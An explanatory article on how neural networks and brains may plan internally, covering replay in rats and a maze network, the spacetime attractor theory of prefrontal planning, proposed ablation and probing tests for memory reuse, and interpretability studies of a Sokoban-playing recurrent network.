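The network learned during training when a rollout was worth the time. It used rollouts on about 30% of steps, more often when it was far from the goal. It needed fewer moves when the designers made it perform more rollouts before setting off, up to at least 15. The improvement was much smaller when the designers blocked the rollouts' results from reaching the network, so most of the benefit came from what the rollouts contained. The network became more likely to take the first step of an imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't.

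The designers compared the network with 94 people who played the same game online. Like the network, people paused longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new route. When the designers made the network follow each person's moves, its probability of choosing a rollout correlated with the person's thinking time at 0.19. But distance to the goal alone correlated with thinking time at 0.27, and after accounting for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07. The network therefore adds only a little to what distance already predicts about when people think.

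They also reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a home location in a maze whose barriers changed between sessions. The replays tended to avoid crossing the current barriers and to pass through the home location. If a replay reached home without crossing a barrier, the rat's next step was more likely to match the replay's first step. This difference wasn't reliable on trials when the rat didn't know where the reward would be. When a rat produced several replays in a row, the later ones were also more likely to reach home, as the model predicts if each replay improves the next.

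The designers could force a rollout in the network and measure how the probability of each move changed, but they could not do this in the rats. A rat that already intended to go the right way might replay that route and then take it, even if the replay had no effect on its choice.

The model shows that replay could guide choices, but it is only a partial example of learned planning. The network learned when to imagine sequences, but its designers built in the ability to do so and explicitly trained it to predict the results of its moves. The Sokoban network had neither this built-in ability nor explicit training in prediction.

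### Neurons for each future step

Most of the prefrontal evidence comes from animals that have to carry out a sequence of actions. Xie and colleagues found in 2022 that separate groups of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex represented the first, second and later items of a sequence the animal was about to reproduce. *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, by El-Gaby and colleagues, reports a related code in mice that learned tasks with the same structure but different goals. Neurons in the mice's frontal cortex tracked progress through the sequence of goals.

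Jensen and colleagues explain that the groups are active at the same time, so their combined activity represents the whole sequence at once. When the animal completes a step, each remaining step moves up one place, which they compare to a conveyor belt. They also note that in the mice, correlations between the activity of different groups reflected the structure of the task, even while the animals rested. A group can be a distinct set of cells, or a pattern spread across many neurons that researchers can separate from the patterns for other steps.

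The monkey task tests working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. The monkeys had to repeat a sequence they had seen, so they didn't have to work out what to do. This makes the result more relevant to the question of reuse, because the neurons that represented future steps were also storing a remembered sequence. If brains use the same code to plan, planning would share parts with working memory, whereas research on imagined events suggests that it shares parts with episodic memory. These two possibilities could lead a researcher to look for planning in different parts of a network.

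### How the spacetime attractor plans

Jensen and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex uses this code to plan, a theory they call the spacetime attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. In their theory, each neuron represents being at a certain place after a certain number of steps, and each attractor represents a whole path.

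The network works by mutual support. A neuron for the kitchen in two steps excites the neurons for neighbouring rooms in one step and in three. Neurons for different places at the same step inhibit each other, since nobody can be in two rooms at once. Each neuron also receives an input representing the reward available at its place and time. If *r*(*d*, *i*) is the activity of the neuron for place *i* in *d* steps, the network settles where

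*r*(*d*, *i*) ∝ exp(*βR*(*d*, *i*)) × Σⱼ *A*(*i*, *j*) *r*(*d* − 1, *j*) × Σₖ *A*(*k*, *i*) *r*(*d* + 1, *k*)

and the activities for each step add up to 1. *R* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly it counts. *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if one action leads from *j* to *i* and 0 if it does not, so the connections between neurons contain a world model. The two sums measure how well a place fits with the steps before and after it.

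In a simple example, an agent starts in a hall with two one-way doors. One leads to a left room and then a far left room, and the other to a right room and then a far right room. The agent gets a reward of 0.08 for being in the left room after one step and 0.2 for being in the far right room after two. Jensen and colleagues set *β* to 9, which turns these rewards into factors of about 2 and 6. Places without a reward get a factor of 1.

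All four neurons start at 0.5. Now update the neurons for the first step. The left room gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the right room gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which become 0.67 and 0.33 after scaling. So far the network prefers the immediate reward. Next update the second step. The far left room gets 1 × 0.67, while the far right room gets 6 × 0.33 = 2, and these scale to 0.25 and 0.75. That preference then feeds back into the first step when the process repeats:

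| Round | Left room | Right room | Far left room | Far right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

By the second round the network favours the right-hand door, and the preference keeps growing. It selects the larger reward over the smaller one without going through the two routes one at a time. Unlike this example, the full model updates all its neurons together, in much smaller steps.

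Whether this counts as search is debatable. The network represents both routes at first and later discards one, but it never compares two complete routes. Jensen and colleagues contrast it with search and suggest that brains use the attractor to plan quickly in familiar places and step-by-step search in new ones.

Jensen and colleagues compared their model with two simpler methods. One stores a single value for each place, and the other stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place. Neither represents when the agent will be in each place, so both fail when a goal moves during the trial. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours their model, because both simpler methods would do better if they represented each place separately at each time.

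### What trained networks learned

A hand-built model shows that a mechanism could work. To find out whether training would produce it, Jensen and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 800 units on a task they call the reward landscape. The networks moved through a four-by-four maze for six steps. Each place had a separate random reward between −1 and +1 at each step, so a good place to visit on the second step might be bad on the third. The networks saw all the rewards during an initial planning period, then acted without seeing them again.

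The researchers trained the networks to copy an optimal agent's moves. They scored only the next move and never required a network to represent later ones. They also penalised high activity and large connection weights to favour efficient solutions.

Probes could decode the agent's location at each future step from the network's activity at the end of the planning period. To check that the probes weren't just reading the current location and predicting where the agent usually goes from there, the researchers trained each probe without trials that had a particular current location, then tested it only on those trials. The probes still worked. The network also encoded future locations by how many steps ahead they were, so a probe trained at step 1 to decode the location at step 3 could decode the location two steps ahead at other times.

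The researchers then tested whether the network's connections encoded the layout of the maze. They found the directions in the network's activity that represented each place at each future step, then measured how strongly the network's weights connected them. The connections between successive steps closely matched the maze's layout, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The correlation with other mazes is presumably high because any two mazes on such a small grid share many links between places, so the evidence is the difference between the two correlations. This is a world model in the stronger sense, because it represents which places lead to which as well as where the agent is.

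In a further experiment, the maze changed on every trial and the networks received the wall positions as input. Their weights stayed fixed, but the effective connections between steps changed to match the current maze. These networks represented future moves from one place to another, and input signalling a wall inhibited the moves that the wall blocked. A researcher who examined only the weights of such a network would find the general structure used across mazes, and would need to examine its activity to identify the current maze.

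Finally, the researchers tested whether the parts of a plan depended on each other. They gave a network a maze with a good path and a slightly worse one, waited for it to settle on the better path, and then stimulated the activity for a single place on the worse path. Weak stimulation had no effect, but strong stimulation switched the whole represented path, including steps that the researchers had not stimulated. This is more informative than a probe because it shows that the representation of one step influences the others. But the test measured only the represented path, not the network's moves. The link to behaviour comes from a separate finding that the network's output weights read mainly from the activity for the next step.

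When the stimulation stopped, the trained networks went back to the better path, whereas the hand-built model could stay on the worse one. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025), which announced the research, describes the trained networks as solving the problems exactly as the team predicted the brain does. This overstates the similarity, given this difference and the additional weak connections the trained networks learned between steps further apart.

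The trained networks also provide some evidence about reuse, since they used largely separate sets of directions for working out a plan and for carrying it out. Information passed from one set to the other when movement began. The network retained the plan but did not simply keep the original pattern active, so a probe trained on the planning period could miss the same plan a moment later.

### Easier tasks did not reliably produce the code

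Jensen and colleagues also trained networks on two easier tasks, one in which the goal stayed still during a trial and one in which it moved. These networks did not reliably learn explicit representations of future steps. Only one of the four combinations of task and training they examined produced a code for future locations that worked across different current locations. In that combination, the goal moved and the network saw the rewards only during the planning period. Even this network failed badly on the reward landscape.

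Some of the networks trained on the easier tasks represented whether they would visit a place at some point in the trial, but not when. This is enough to reach a goal that stays where it is. Networks trained on the reward landscape could also solve the easier tasks, but they needed larger weights and more activity to do so. Networks needed roughly 300 units to learn the full code, and smaller ones did worse on the reward landscape.

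So a network can reach distant goals without an explicit code for each step. A researcher who looked only for the position three steps ahead would have found little in some of these networks, and might have missed the less specific information they did contain. The reward landscape is also an unusual task, designed so that timing matters at every step, so we can't infer from its results how often training produces step-by-step plans on other tasks.

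### Objections from the reviewers

One referee objected in the published reviews of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan, since the network receives the reward for every place at every future time. The theory leaves the work of computing those rewards to other parts of the brain.

The objection is strongest for the moving goal, where the inputs specify exactly where the goal will be at each step. It is weaker for the reward landscape, where the inputs are 96 numbers, one for each of 16 places at six steps. The highest rewards at successive steps will often be in places that are not connected, so the network still has to find the best sequence that the maze allows. The current version of the paper acknowledges that its networks receive the true rewards. It suggests that brains may get this information from explicit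 instructions, from knowledge of the situation, or from regions such as the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex. These are reasonable candidates, but the paper does not propose a mechanism.

The other referee considered the short planning horizon perhaps the most important limitation. The main experiments involve only six steps in a tiny maze. The hand-built model did reliably plan 15 steps ahead in a larger maze, and sometimes 30, in simulations that had no noise and restricted the reward input using the known distance to the goal. A two-level version, with one level planning routes between regions and the other planning steps within them, handled a journey of 40 steps. Jensen and colleagues also argue that people rarely plan more than six or seven steps ahead at one level of detail. But all the longer plans come from hand-built models, so it is still unknown whether training would produce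 them.

Both referees questioned whether the networks are attractors. A strict attractor should hold its pattern without continued input specifying what to represent, and one referee noted that the networks ran for too short a time to show this. The revised paper states that the stable patterns of the hand-built model depend on its inputs. The trained networks kept their plans after the reward input stopped, but they only needed to do so for six moves. Their return to the better path after stimulation shows that they resist disturbance. It also suggests that they had only one stable path in that situation, rather than several that a brief input could select between.

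The result may not be specific to planning. Recurrent networks might develop some code for time in any task that has a fixed length and involves the future. The easier tasks are some evidence against this, since they also had a fixed maximum length and mostly didn't produce the code. But the same code appears in work on pure sequence memory, and *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (2025) derives simultaneous codes for future steps from a different model. Finding such a code in the brain would therefore not be enough to confirm the spacetime attractor.

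The theory makes predictions that would be harder to explain in other ways. Stimulating the neurons that represent a place three steps ahead should make an animal more likely to go there, and to arrive after three steps. The connections between groups of neurons should also match the layout of the animal's surroundings. Jensen and colleagues write that existing data can't test the theory directly, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre announced plans to test it in real brains.

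## What should a researcher look for inside a network if memory and planning share parts?

Research on people and animals suggests five things to look for in a network that may plan with the parts it uses for memory:

- Damage to the parts that retrieve information should harm planning more than it harms comparable tasks.
- The network's codes for present things should also represent planned ones.
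- Its plans should combine familiar parts in ways it has not seen before.
- Its future steps should appear either one after another or all at once in separate codes.
- It should do some of its planning before the moment of choice.

Except where a source is named, these predictions and the tests below are extrapolated from findings about brains. The brain researchers did not propose them for trained networks.

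### Why overlap is weak evidence

A researcher could start by finding the parts of a network that are active during recall and checking whether they are also active during planning. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, warns brain researchers about this kind of argument, known as reverse inference. Researchers see activity in a region and conclude that a mental process is occurring because earlier studies found the region active during that process. The conclusion is certain only if no other process activates the region.

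Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a frontal region known for its role in language, supports the reverse inference that a task involves language. In a database of brain scans, the region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely when language was involved. Seeing that activity should raise someone's estimate that a task involved language from 50% to 69%. By convention, statisticians treat a ratio below 3 as weak evidence.

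Unrelated tasks also share parts in networks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model. In one, the model read that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave someone a ring, and it had to name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, it had to give the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 served both tasks. Both tasks involve finding an earlier word and copying it, and neither requires planning. If a recall task and a planning task shared this many heads, the reason might also be a simple step common to both.

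It is also not enough for the overlap to exceed chance. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found the connections responsible for ten language tasks in five models. A typical pair of tasks shared only 11% of the connections used by either task, yet nearly every pair overlapped significantly more than randomly chosen connections would.

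Overlap is more informative when it leads to a successful intervention. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour task run more like the name task, and accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. To test whether memory and planning share parts, researchers also need to intervene and to include a third task that involves neither memory nor planning.

### Damage to retrieval should harm planning

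*A Role for the Left Angular Gyrus in Episodic Simulation and Memory* (Thakral, Madore and Schacter, 2017) provides a good model for experiments on networks. It reports that magnetic stimulation of the left angular gyrus made both memories and imagined futures less specific. As a control, the researchers also stimulated each of the 16 participants at the top of the head, which helps rule out an effect of stimulation anywhere on the head. They also had participants list words related to a cue. Disrupting the angular gyrus had no significant effect on the number of related words, which helps rule out a general decline in performance.

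A researcher could ablate the heads that a network uses to retrieve earlier information, then test recall, planning and a control task. Ablating an equal number of random heads would serve the same purpose as the second stimulation site. The numbers below are invented and show percentage accuracy for three networks, with the drop from the original score in brackets. For simplicity, ablating random heads has the same effect in all three.

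| Condition | Recall | Planning | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 random heads ablated | 86 (4) | 86 (4) | 86 (4) |
| 20 retrieval heads ablated, network A | 50 (40) | 58 (32) | 84 (6) |
| 20 retrieval heads ablated, network B | 50 (40) | 54 (36) | 52 (38) |
| 20 retrieval heads ablated, network C | 50 (40) | 84 (6) | 85 (5) |

In network A, ablating the retrieval heads lowers the planning score by 32 points, 28 more than ablating random heads does. The control score falls only 2 points more than it does with random heads. The extra harm to planning is 28 − 2 = 26 points, which is evidence that recall and planning share parts. The same calculation for network B gives 32 − 34 = −2, because losing its retrieval heads harms the network generally. Network C gives 2 − 1 = 1, and only recall gets worse, as we would expect if recall and planning used separate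 systems. Without the control task, networks A and B would look almost the same.

The random heads matter too, because any ablation might impair planning. If ablating random heads in network A had reduced planning to 60 instead of 86, ablating the retrieval heads would have reduced it by only 2 points more, and the evidence for shared machinery would have disappeared. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a similar problem in studies of brain damage, where two tasks can depend on one resource but performance on them can decline differently as it runs out.

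Even if a result like network A's is real, the heads might only supply facts about the present, since a network that can't retrieve the position of a wall can't plan a route around it. To check this, researchers could compare one-move and five-move problems that depend on the same facts. If the heads only supply facts, removing them should harm performance on both about equally. Longer problems also offer more chances for error, so researchers should compare any difference in harm with the difference that random ablation produces.

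### Choosing what to ablate, and how

Comparing the results with those from damaging random units can change the conclusion. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), researchers damaged units selected for their role in language, and the models' errors resembled those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. But damaging equally large random sets of units matched the patients' overall results just as well, so the resemblance did not depend on which units the researchers chose.

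A fair random set should also come from the same layers as the selected heads, since heads in different layers may do different work. *Thought Anchors* (2025) matched its sets by layer, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) averaged over five random selections so that one unusual draw could not determine the result.

The memory and planning tasks need similar scores before ablation, and those scores need to be high enough for a drop to show. In one experiment in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), the models answered only 13–29% of questions correctly beforehand, so a decline would have been hard to detect.

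The method of ablation also matters. In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), researchers replaced the outputs of two sets of five heads with average values. Replacing either set lowered a maths score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers then set the outputs to zero instead, as a more aggressive test. However, Hanna and colleagues warn that zeroing can do damage unrelated to a component's role, because the rest of the network rarely receives zeros from it. A researcher should choose the method before seeing the results, then check whether the same pattern appears with another method.

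How researchers select components can reverse a finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ablated neurons associated with particular languages. The difference between languages reversed when they used another method to rank the neurons.

Removing parts of a network can damage some abilities more than others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core set of parameters disrupted every language, while removing language-specific ones had more selective effects. The experiment closest to the three-task design is in *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), which masked heads used to retrieve information and tested recall of stored knowledge, then did the reverse. It compared the results with those from masking equal numbers of random heads, but did not include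 a planning task.

Results like network C's would not prove that recall and planning use separate modules, even if researchers also found other heads whose loss harmed planning but not recall. Psychologists call this pair of opposite results a double dissociation, and have often taken it as evidence of separate modules. But *Commentary on Thomas* describes a single network, trained by David Plaut, that used the same two sets of connections, to different degrees, for both concrete and abstract words. Damage to one set mainly harmed its processing of abstract words, and damage to the other mainly harmed its processing of concrete ones. Bullinaria adds that in very small networks, a single unit can act as a module and produce a dissociation that would not occur in a larger network. This matters for the small navigation networks in which planning is easiest to study.

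### The same codes for present and planned things

When people imagine events, brain regions that represent people and places in other tasks also respond to imagined ones. If a network reuses content in the same way, a probe trained on present things should also detect planned ones.

A researcher could train a probe to detect a box that is now on a square, then apply it without further training when the network is only planning to put a box there. Human replay research uses a version of this test when it trains classifiers on brain activity recorded while people view pictures, then applies them to activity during rest or deliberation.

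The planned item must not already be in the input, because the probe might detect that copy instead of a plan. For this reason, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) excludes cases in which the future word already appears in the prompt. Researchers also need to test the probe on examples they did not use to select it. When Wu and colleagues measured how well single neurons distinguished one concept from others, the score was about 6 on the examples used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new ones.

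If a probe trained on remembered items fails on planned items, but a second probe trained directly on plans succeeds, that would count against content reuse. It would not rule out machinery reuse. If the first probe does work on planned items, the researcher still needs to change the representation it reads and see whether the network's choice changes.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

People can imagine events that combine details from separate memories. Kurth-Nelson, Behrens and colleagues (2022), in *Replay and compositional computation*, argue that replay does something similar. In one experiment the paper describes, participants saw eight pictures in a scrambled order and used a rule to sort them into two sequences. While the participants rested, their brain signals replayed the pictures in the sorted order, which the participants had never seen. A signal for each picture's position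 in its sequence accompanied the signal for the picture itself.

In another experiment, people had 3.5 seconds to work out how to build a shape from familiar blocks. Their brain signals first paired each block with a block they knew would be in the solution. Later signals linked the other two blocks that belonged in the shape. This looks like testing possible arrangements, but nobody disrupted this replay to find out whether people needed it to solve the task.

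A network that uses parts of its memory to plan should have codes for individual steps that it can combine in new orders. To test this, a researcher could train a navigation network on every corridor in a maze but withhold some pairs of start and goal, so that the routes between them join known corridors in unfamiliar ways. Probes trained on familiar routes should decode the new route before the network moves. If the researcher replaces the code for one corridor with the code for another, the network should change that part of its route and adjust the steps around it.

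Familiar routes of the same length would control for difficulty. Some of the new routes should also lead away from the goal at first, as in Pereira and colleagues' mouse mazes.

It would count against recombination if the network handled familiar routes but failed on the new ones, or if its activity on a new route closely matched one whole route from training. If the network succeeds on new routes but the probes can't read them, it may be planning in some other way. This test is best suited to small networks that researchers train themselves, because researchers rarely know every combination in a large language model's training data.

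### Future steps in sequence or all together

Rats' hippocampal cells represent places along a path one after another, while groups of neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex represent several future steps at once. A network could use either format. To find out which, a researcher could train a separate probe for each future step at each internal update of a recurrent network or each layer of a transformer.

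Four future moves and four updates require 16 probes, one for each move at each update. If the network goes through its plan in sequence, the first move might be readable only at the first update, the second move only at the second, and so on. If it represents the moves together, all four should be readable at the same update. Each move should also have a separate code, so a probe trained on the second move should do badly at reading the third.

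A network might also take longer to work out distant moves. Those moves would then become readable later, which could look like a sequence, but the earlier moves would stay readable instead of fading. The researcher also needs to repeat Jensen and colleagues' check that the probes aren't guessing future moves from the current position.

This use of activity patterns, which Henson (2006) calls forward inference, is better than reverse inference because the two possibilities predict different patterns. The prediction would fail if each later move could be decoded only just before the network made it, or if the network represented the places it would visit but not their order. Neither result would show that the network doesn't plan, since some trained networks reach their goals without an explicit code for each step.

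### Planning before the moment of choice

Animals may also plan while they rest and use the results later. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used electric current to interrupt rats' replay after each day's training. These rats learned more slowly than rats given the same current a tenth of a second later.

A network could store the results of planning in its weights during training. AlphaGo, which was designed to search through possible Go moves, uses the results of its searches to train a network that suggests good moves. Someone who examined that network only while it chose a move might think it was acting from habit. If a network's weights no longer change, a researcher can instead look for plans stored in its activations.

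For example, a recurrent network could receive a maze as input, wait for several updates, and then choose a direction. The researcher would replace its activations during the wait with those from a run on another maze, where the best direction is different. If the network then chooses the best direction for the other maze, its choice depended on stored information. But it might have stored only the maze and worked out the route at the last moment. To test this, the researcher could allow it very little computation after the wait. The network should still choose well if it stored a plan, but do much worse if it stored only the maze.

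In a language model, early information about later words may be a by-product of choosing the next word. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) finds that this is mostly the case in small models like GPT-2, but that larger ones prepare more for later words. A researcher therefore needs to compare how much the stored information helps the model's immediate output with how much it helps the later choice. Advance planning would be less likely if replacing the early activations had no effect on the later choice, or if the network always needed more computation at the moment of choice.

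### A practical order for the tests

Probes take relatively little compute, so it makes sense to use them first and save interventions for the most promising places. Nainani and colleagues estimate that checking every feature at every position would take more than four million tests for a single prompt. To reduce this number, they first find the features that affect the next word, then keep those that point to a particular later word. Finally, they steer the remaining features to see whether the text changes.

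| Prediction | Experiment | Main control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and planned things share a code | Apply a probe trained on present things to plans | Planned item is absent from the input | Only a probe trained on plans can read them |
| Future steps appear in sequence or together | Probe each future step at each stage | Leave some current positions out of probe training | Steps are unreadable in advance, or have no order |
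| Plans combine familiar parts in new ways | Withhold combinations from training, then swap parts of a plan | Familiar problems of equal length | The network fails on new combinations or copies an old plan |
| Some planning happens before the choice | Replace earlier activations and limit later computation | Measure the effect on immediate output | Earlier activations have no effect on the later choice |
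| Planning depends on retrieval machinery | Ablate retrieval heads and test three tasks | Random heads from the same layers, and a non-planning task | Planning suffers no more than the control task |

A first step that takes little compute can miss real plans. For example, Nainani and colleagues look for features that directly promote the planned word, so they could overlook a plan that the model represents in another form. Researchers can use ablation without knowing how the network represents its plans, so it is worth trying on some networks even when the probes find nothing. If the ablation then selectively harms planning, the network may be reusing memory mechanisms without reusing the content of memory.

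## Does a network trained on Sokoban plan internally?

Sokoban is well suited to research on planning because some mistakes are permanent. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Standard levels have an eight-by-eight playable area with four boxes and four target squares. The player earns a small reward for each box that reaches a target, but pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target may block a corridor the player needs later.

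A program generates the levels, and the usual training set contains 900,000 of them. Researchers test networks on levels outside this set to rule out memorised responses.

### A network without a built-in planner

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the recurrent network that most of the later work examines. The network's memory has three layers, each holding 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates each number by applying a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to the squares around it, so most information spreads one square per update. The three layers run three times before each move, and their contents carry over to the next move. Training was model-free, and the network has no built-in search or world model.

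After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of the test levels. In the same set-up, a network with a built-in ability to simulate future moves solved 84%, though its designers had reported 90% with somewhat different training. The first network had trained only with four boxes, and its performance fell by just 3.5% when it was tested with seven.

The test that most interested later researchers gave trained networks extra time to compute before they moved. Guez and colleagues made the networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change during those steps, yet the networks then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network whose memory was not shaped like the board did not improve.

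Guez and colleagues treat this as a behavioural sign of planning, along with handling new situations and learning from few examples. But a network might also need several updates to recognise a complicated pattern before it produces a habitual response. Researchers had to look inside the network to distinguish planning from this slower pattern recognition.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the network and guessed what form a plan might take. For every square, they defined two facts about the future: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

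They then trained linear probes to predict these values from a single square of the network's memory. Each probe takes only 32 numbers as input and has 160 weights. The comparison probes instead use the board that the network receives as input.

Most squares have the value "never", and a probe could be right about most of them by always predicting "never". So the researchers used the F1 score, which falls if a probe misses squares with a given value or assigns that value to other squares, and averaged it over the five values. A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives averages calculated from their published results, with ranges across the network's three layers.

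| What the probe reads | Player's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the network's memory | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| One square of the input | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Nine squares of the network's memory | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Nine squares of the input | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison is too easy to beat, since one square of the input doesn't show whether a wall is beside it. The nine-square comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large. The network's memory at each square contains information about the future that a simple probe can't get from the nearby squares of the board.

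Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of moves in order. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the player's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than probes trained on the input. The network seems to organise its plan mainly by place, unlike the codes in monkey prefrontal cortex that separate a sequence by step.

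The decoded plan also changed before the player moved. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 updates, the plan became a better prediction of the network's later actions. Several chains of planned pushes grew at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor that the box would have blocked, and later updates replaced this with a longer route. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them.

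These examples come from levels the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, so they show what can happen but not how often. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan did not always change.

Another test used a corridor with a box and a target at its far end. The player started next to a second box, which it could push straight onto a target at the entrance, but doing so would cut off the box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of standing still to do as well when it was fourteen squares long.

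Any network that passes information between neighbouring squares would take longer on a longer corridor, so the delay alone doesn't show that this network was planning. The decoded plans are more convincing evidence. At first they included the fatal push. A planned path then extended backward from the far end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way.

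### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited these plans to find out whether the network uses them. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the shorter option.

The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. On the first square of the long route, they added the probe's direction for the appropriate move. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

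In the third layer, the edits succeeded in 98.8% of the levels with two paths for the player, compared with 27.8% for edits using random directions. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The box results were less clear in the first layer, at 56.2% and 31.5%, and success with random directions varied widely from one set to another.

One objection is that writing "never" along a route may simply close it, leaving the network only one other option. This probably explains part of the result, because success fell when the researchers left out the "never" edits, especially for the player's own path. But another experiment, which used 200 levels with a corridor like the one described above, is harder to explain that way. The network could not solve any of these levels without extra time, but adding a single planned step in the corridor allowed it to solve some of them. The edit supplied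 part of the plan that the network would otherwise have needed more updates to form.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested edits on difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. The probe predicts which way a box will go from a given square but not when, so this doesn't mean that the network has worked out the timing of its next 50 moves.

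When the researchers used this probe to change the direction of a push, the network made the new push in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have left a box obviously stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%. This test is more lenient, but it makes sense to allow for a network that avoids such pushes. Editing the player's own planned direction succeeded in only 20.7% of cases on the lenient test.

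When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. Editing a plan therefore influences the network without committing it to that plan, as we would expect if the network keeps revising its plans while it acts.

### Pacing to gain time

If extra updates improve the plan, a network could benefit from delaying its first important push. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Each step incurs a small penalty, so the circling looks like a mistake. The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

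At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other games. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 points per step otherwise. This fits the idea that pacing provides time to plan, but a worse plan also has more room to improve, whatever the player is doing.

Replacing the cycles with waiting gives better evidence. When the researchers made the player stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also stopped the player just before a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, so the cycles seem to have been useful mostly for the time they took.

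The researchers also trained new networks that could choose to stand still, and varied the penalty for doing so. When the penalty was lower, the networks stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same. Training therefore seems to have favoured delay itself, although the researchers think a few cycles are accidental.

The extra time mainly prevents hasty pushes. When the network stood still for six steps, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, its failed attempts had placed the first box about four steps too early. Unlike the maze network of Jensen and colleagues, which had a separate action for imagining a route, this one learned to gain time with ordinary moves.

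### How the network builds a plan

Probes and edits show that a plan exists and influences behaviour, but not how the network constructs it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this process in the network's weights.

The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 represent planned movement. Most of these path channels can be read directly, without a probe. For example, a strong value on a square in a "box down" channel means that the player will push a box down when it is on that square. Other channels mark targets, boxes or the player, or pick out the next move. The researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 21 channels.

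To check these labels, the researchers erased what each channel had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute the channel's value from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced the success rate by 41.3%. The path channels matter more for carrying a plan forward, but the others also contribute.

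Editing the path channels also worked better than editing the directions that probes had found. On the lenient test, edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the player's movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers conclude that the probes had mixed the real plan with information that was only correlated with it. So when an edit based on a probe fails, the network may still be using the information that the probe was meant to find.

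Short-term channels mostly represent pushes due within about ten steps, and long-term channels represent later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the player has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel. The channels therefore encode time roughly, as two broad periods rather than individual steps.

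The network builds a plan in four ways:

- **Starting.** Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
- **Extending.** Other kernels copy a planned push to the next square, forward from a box or backward from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner.
- **Pruning.** Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the route, weakening it.
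- **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest one suppresses the rest. The researchers call this winner-takes-all.

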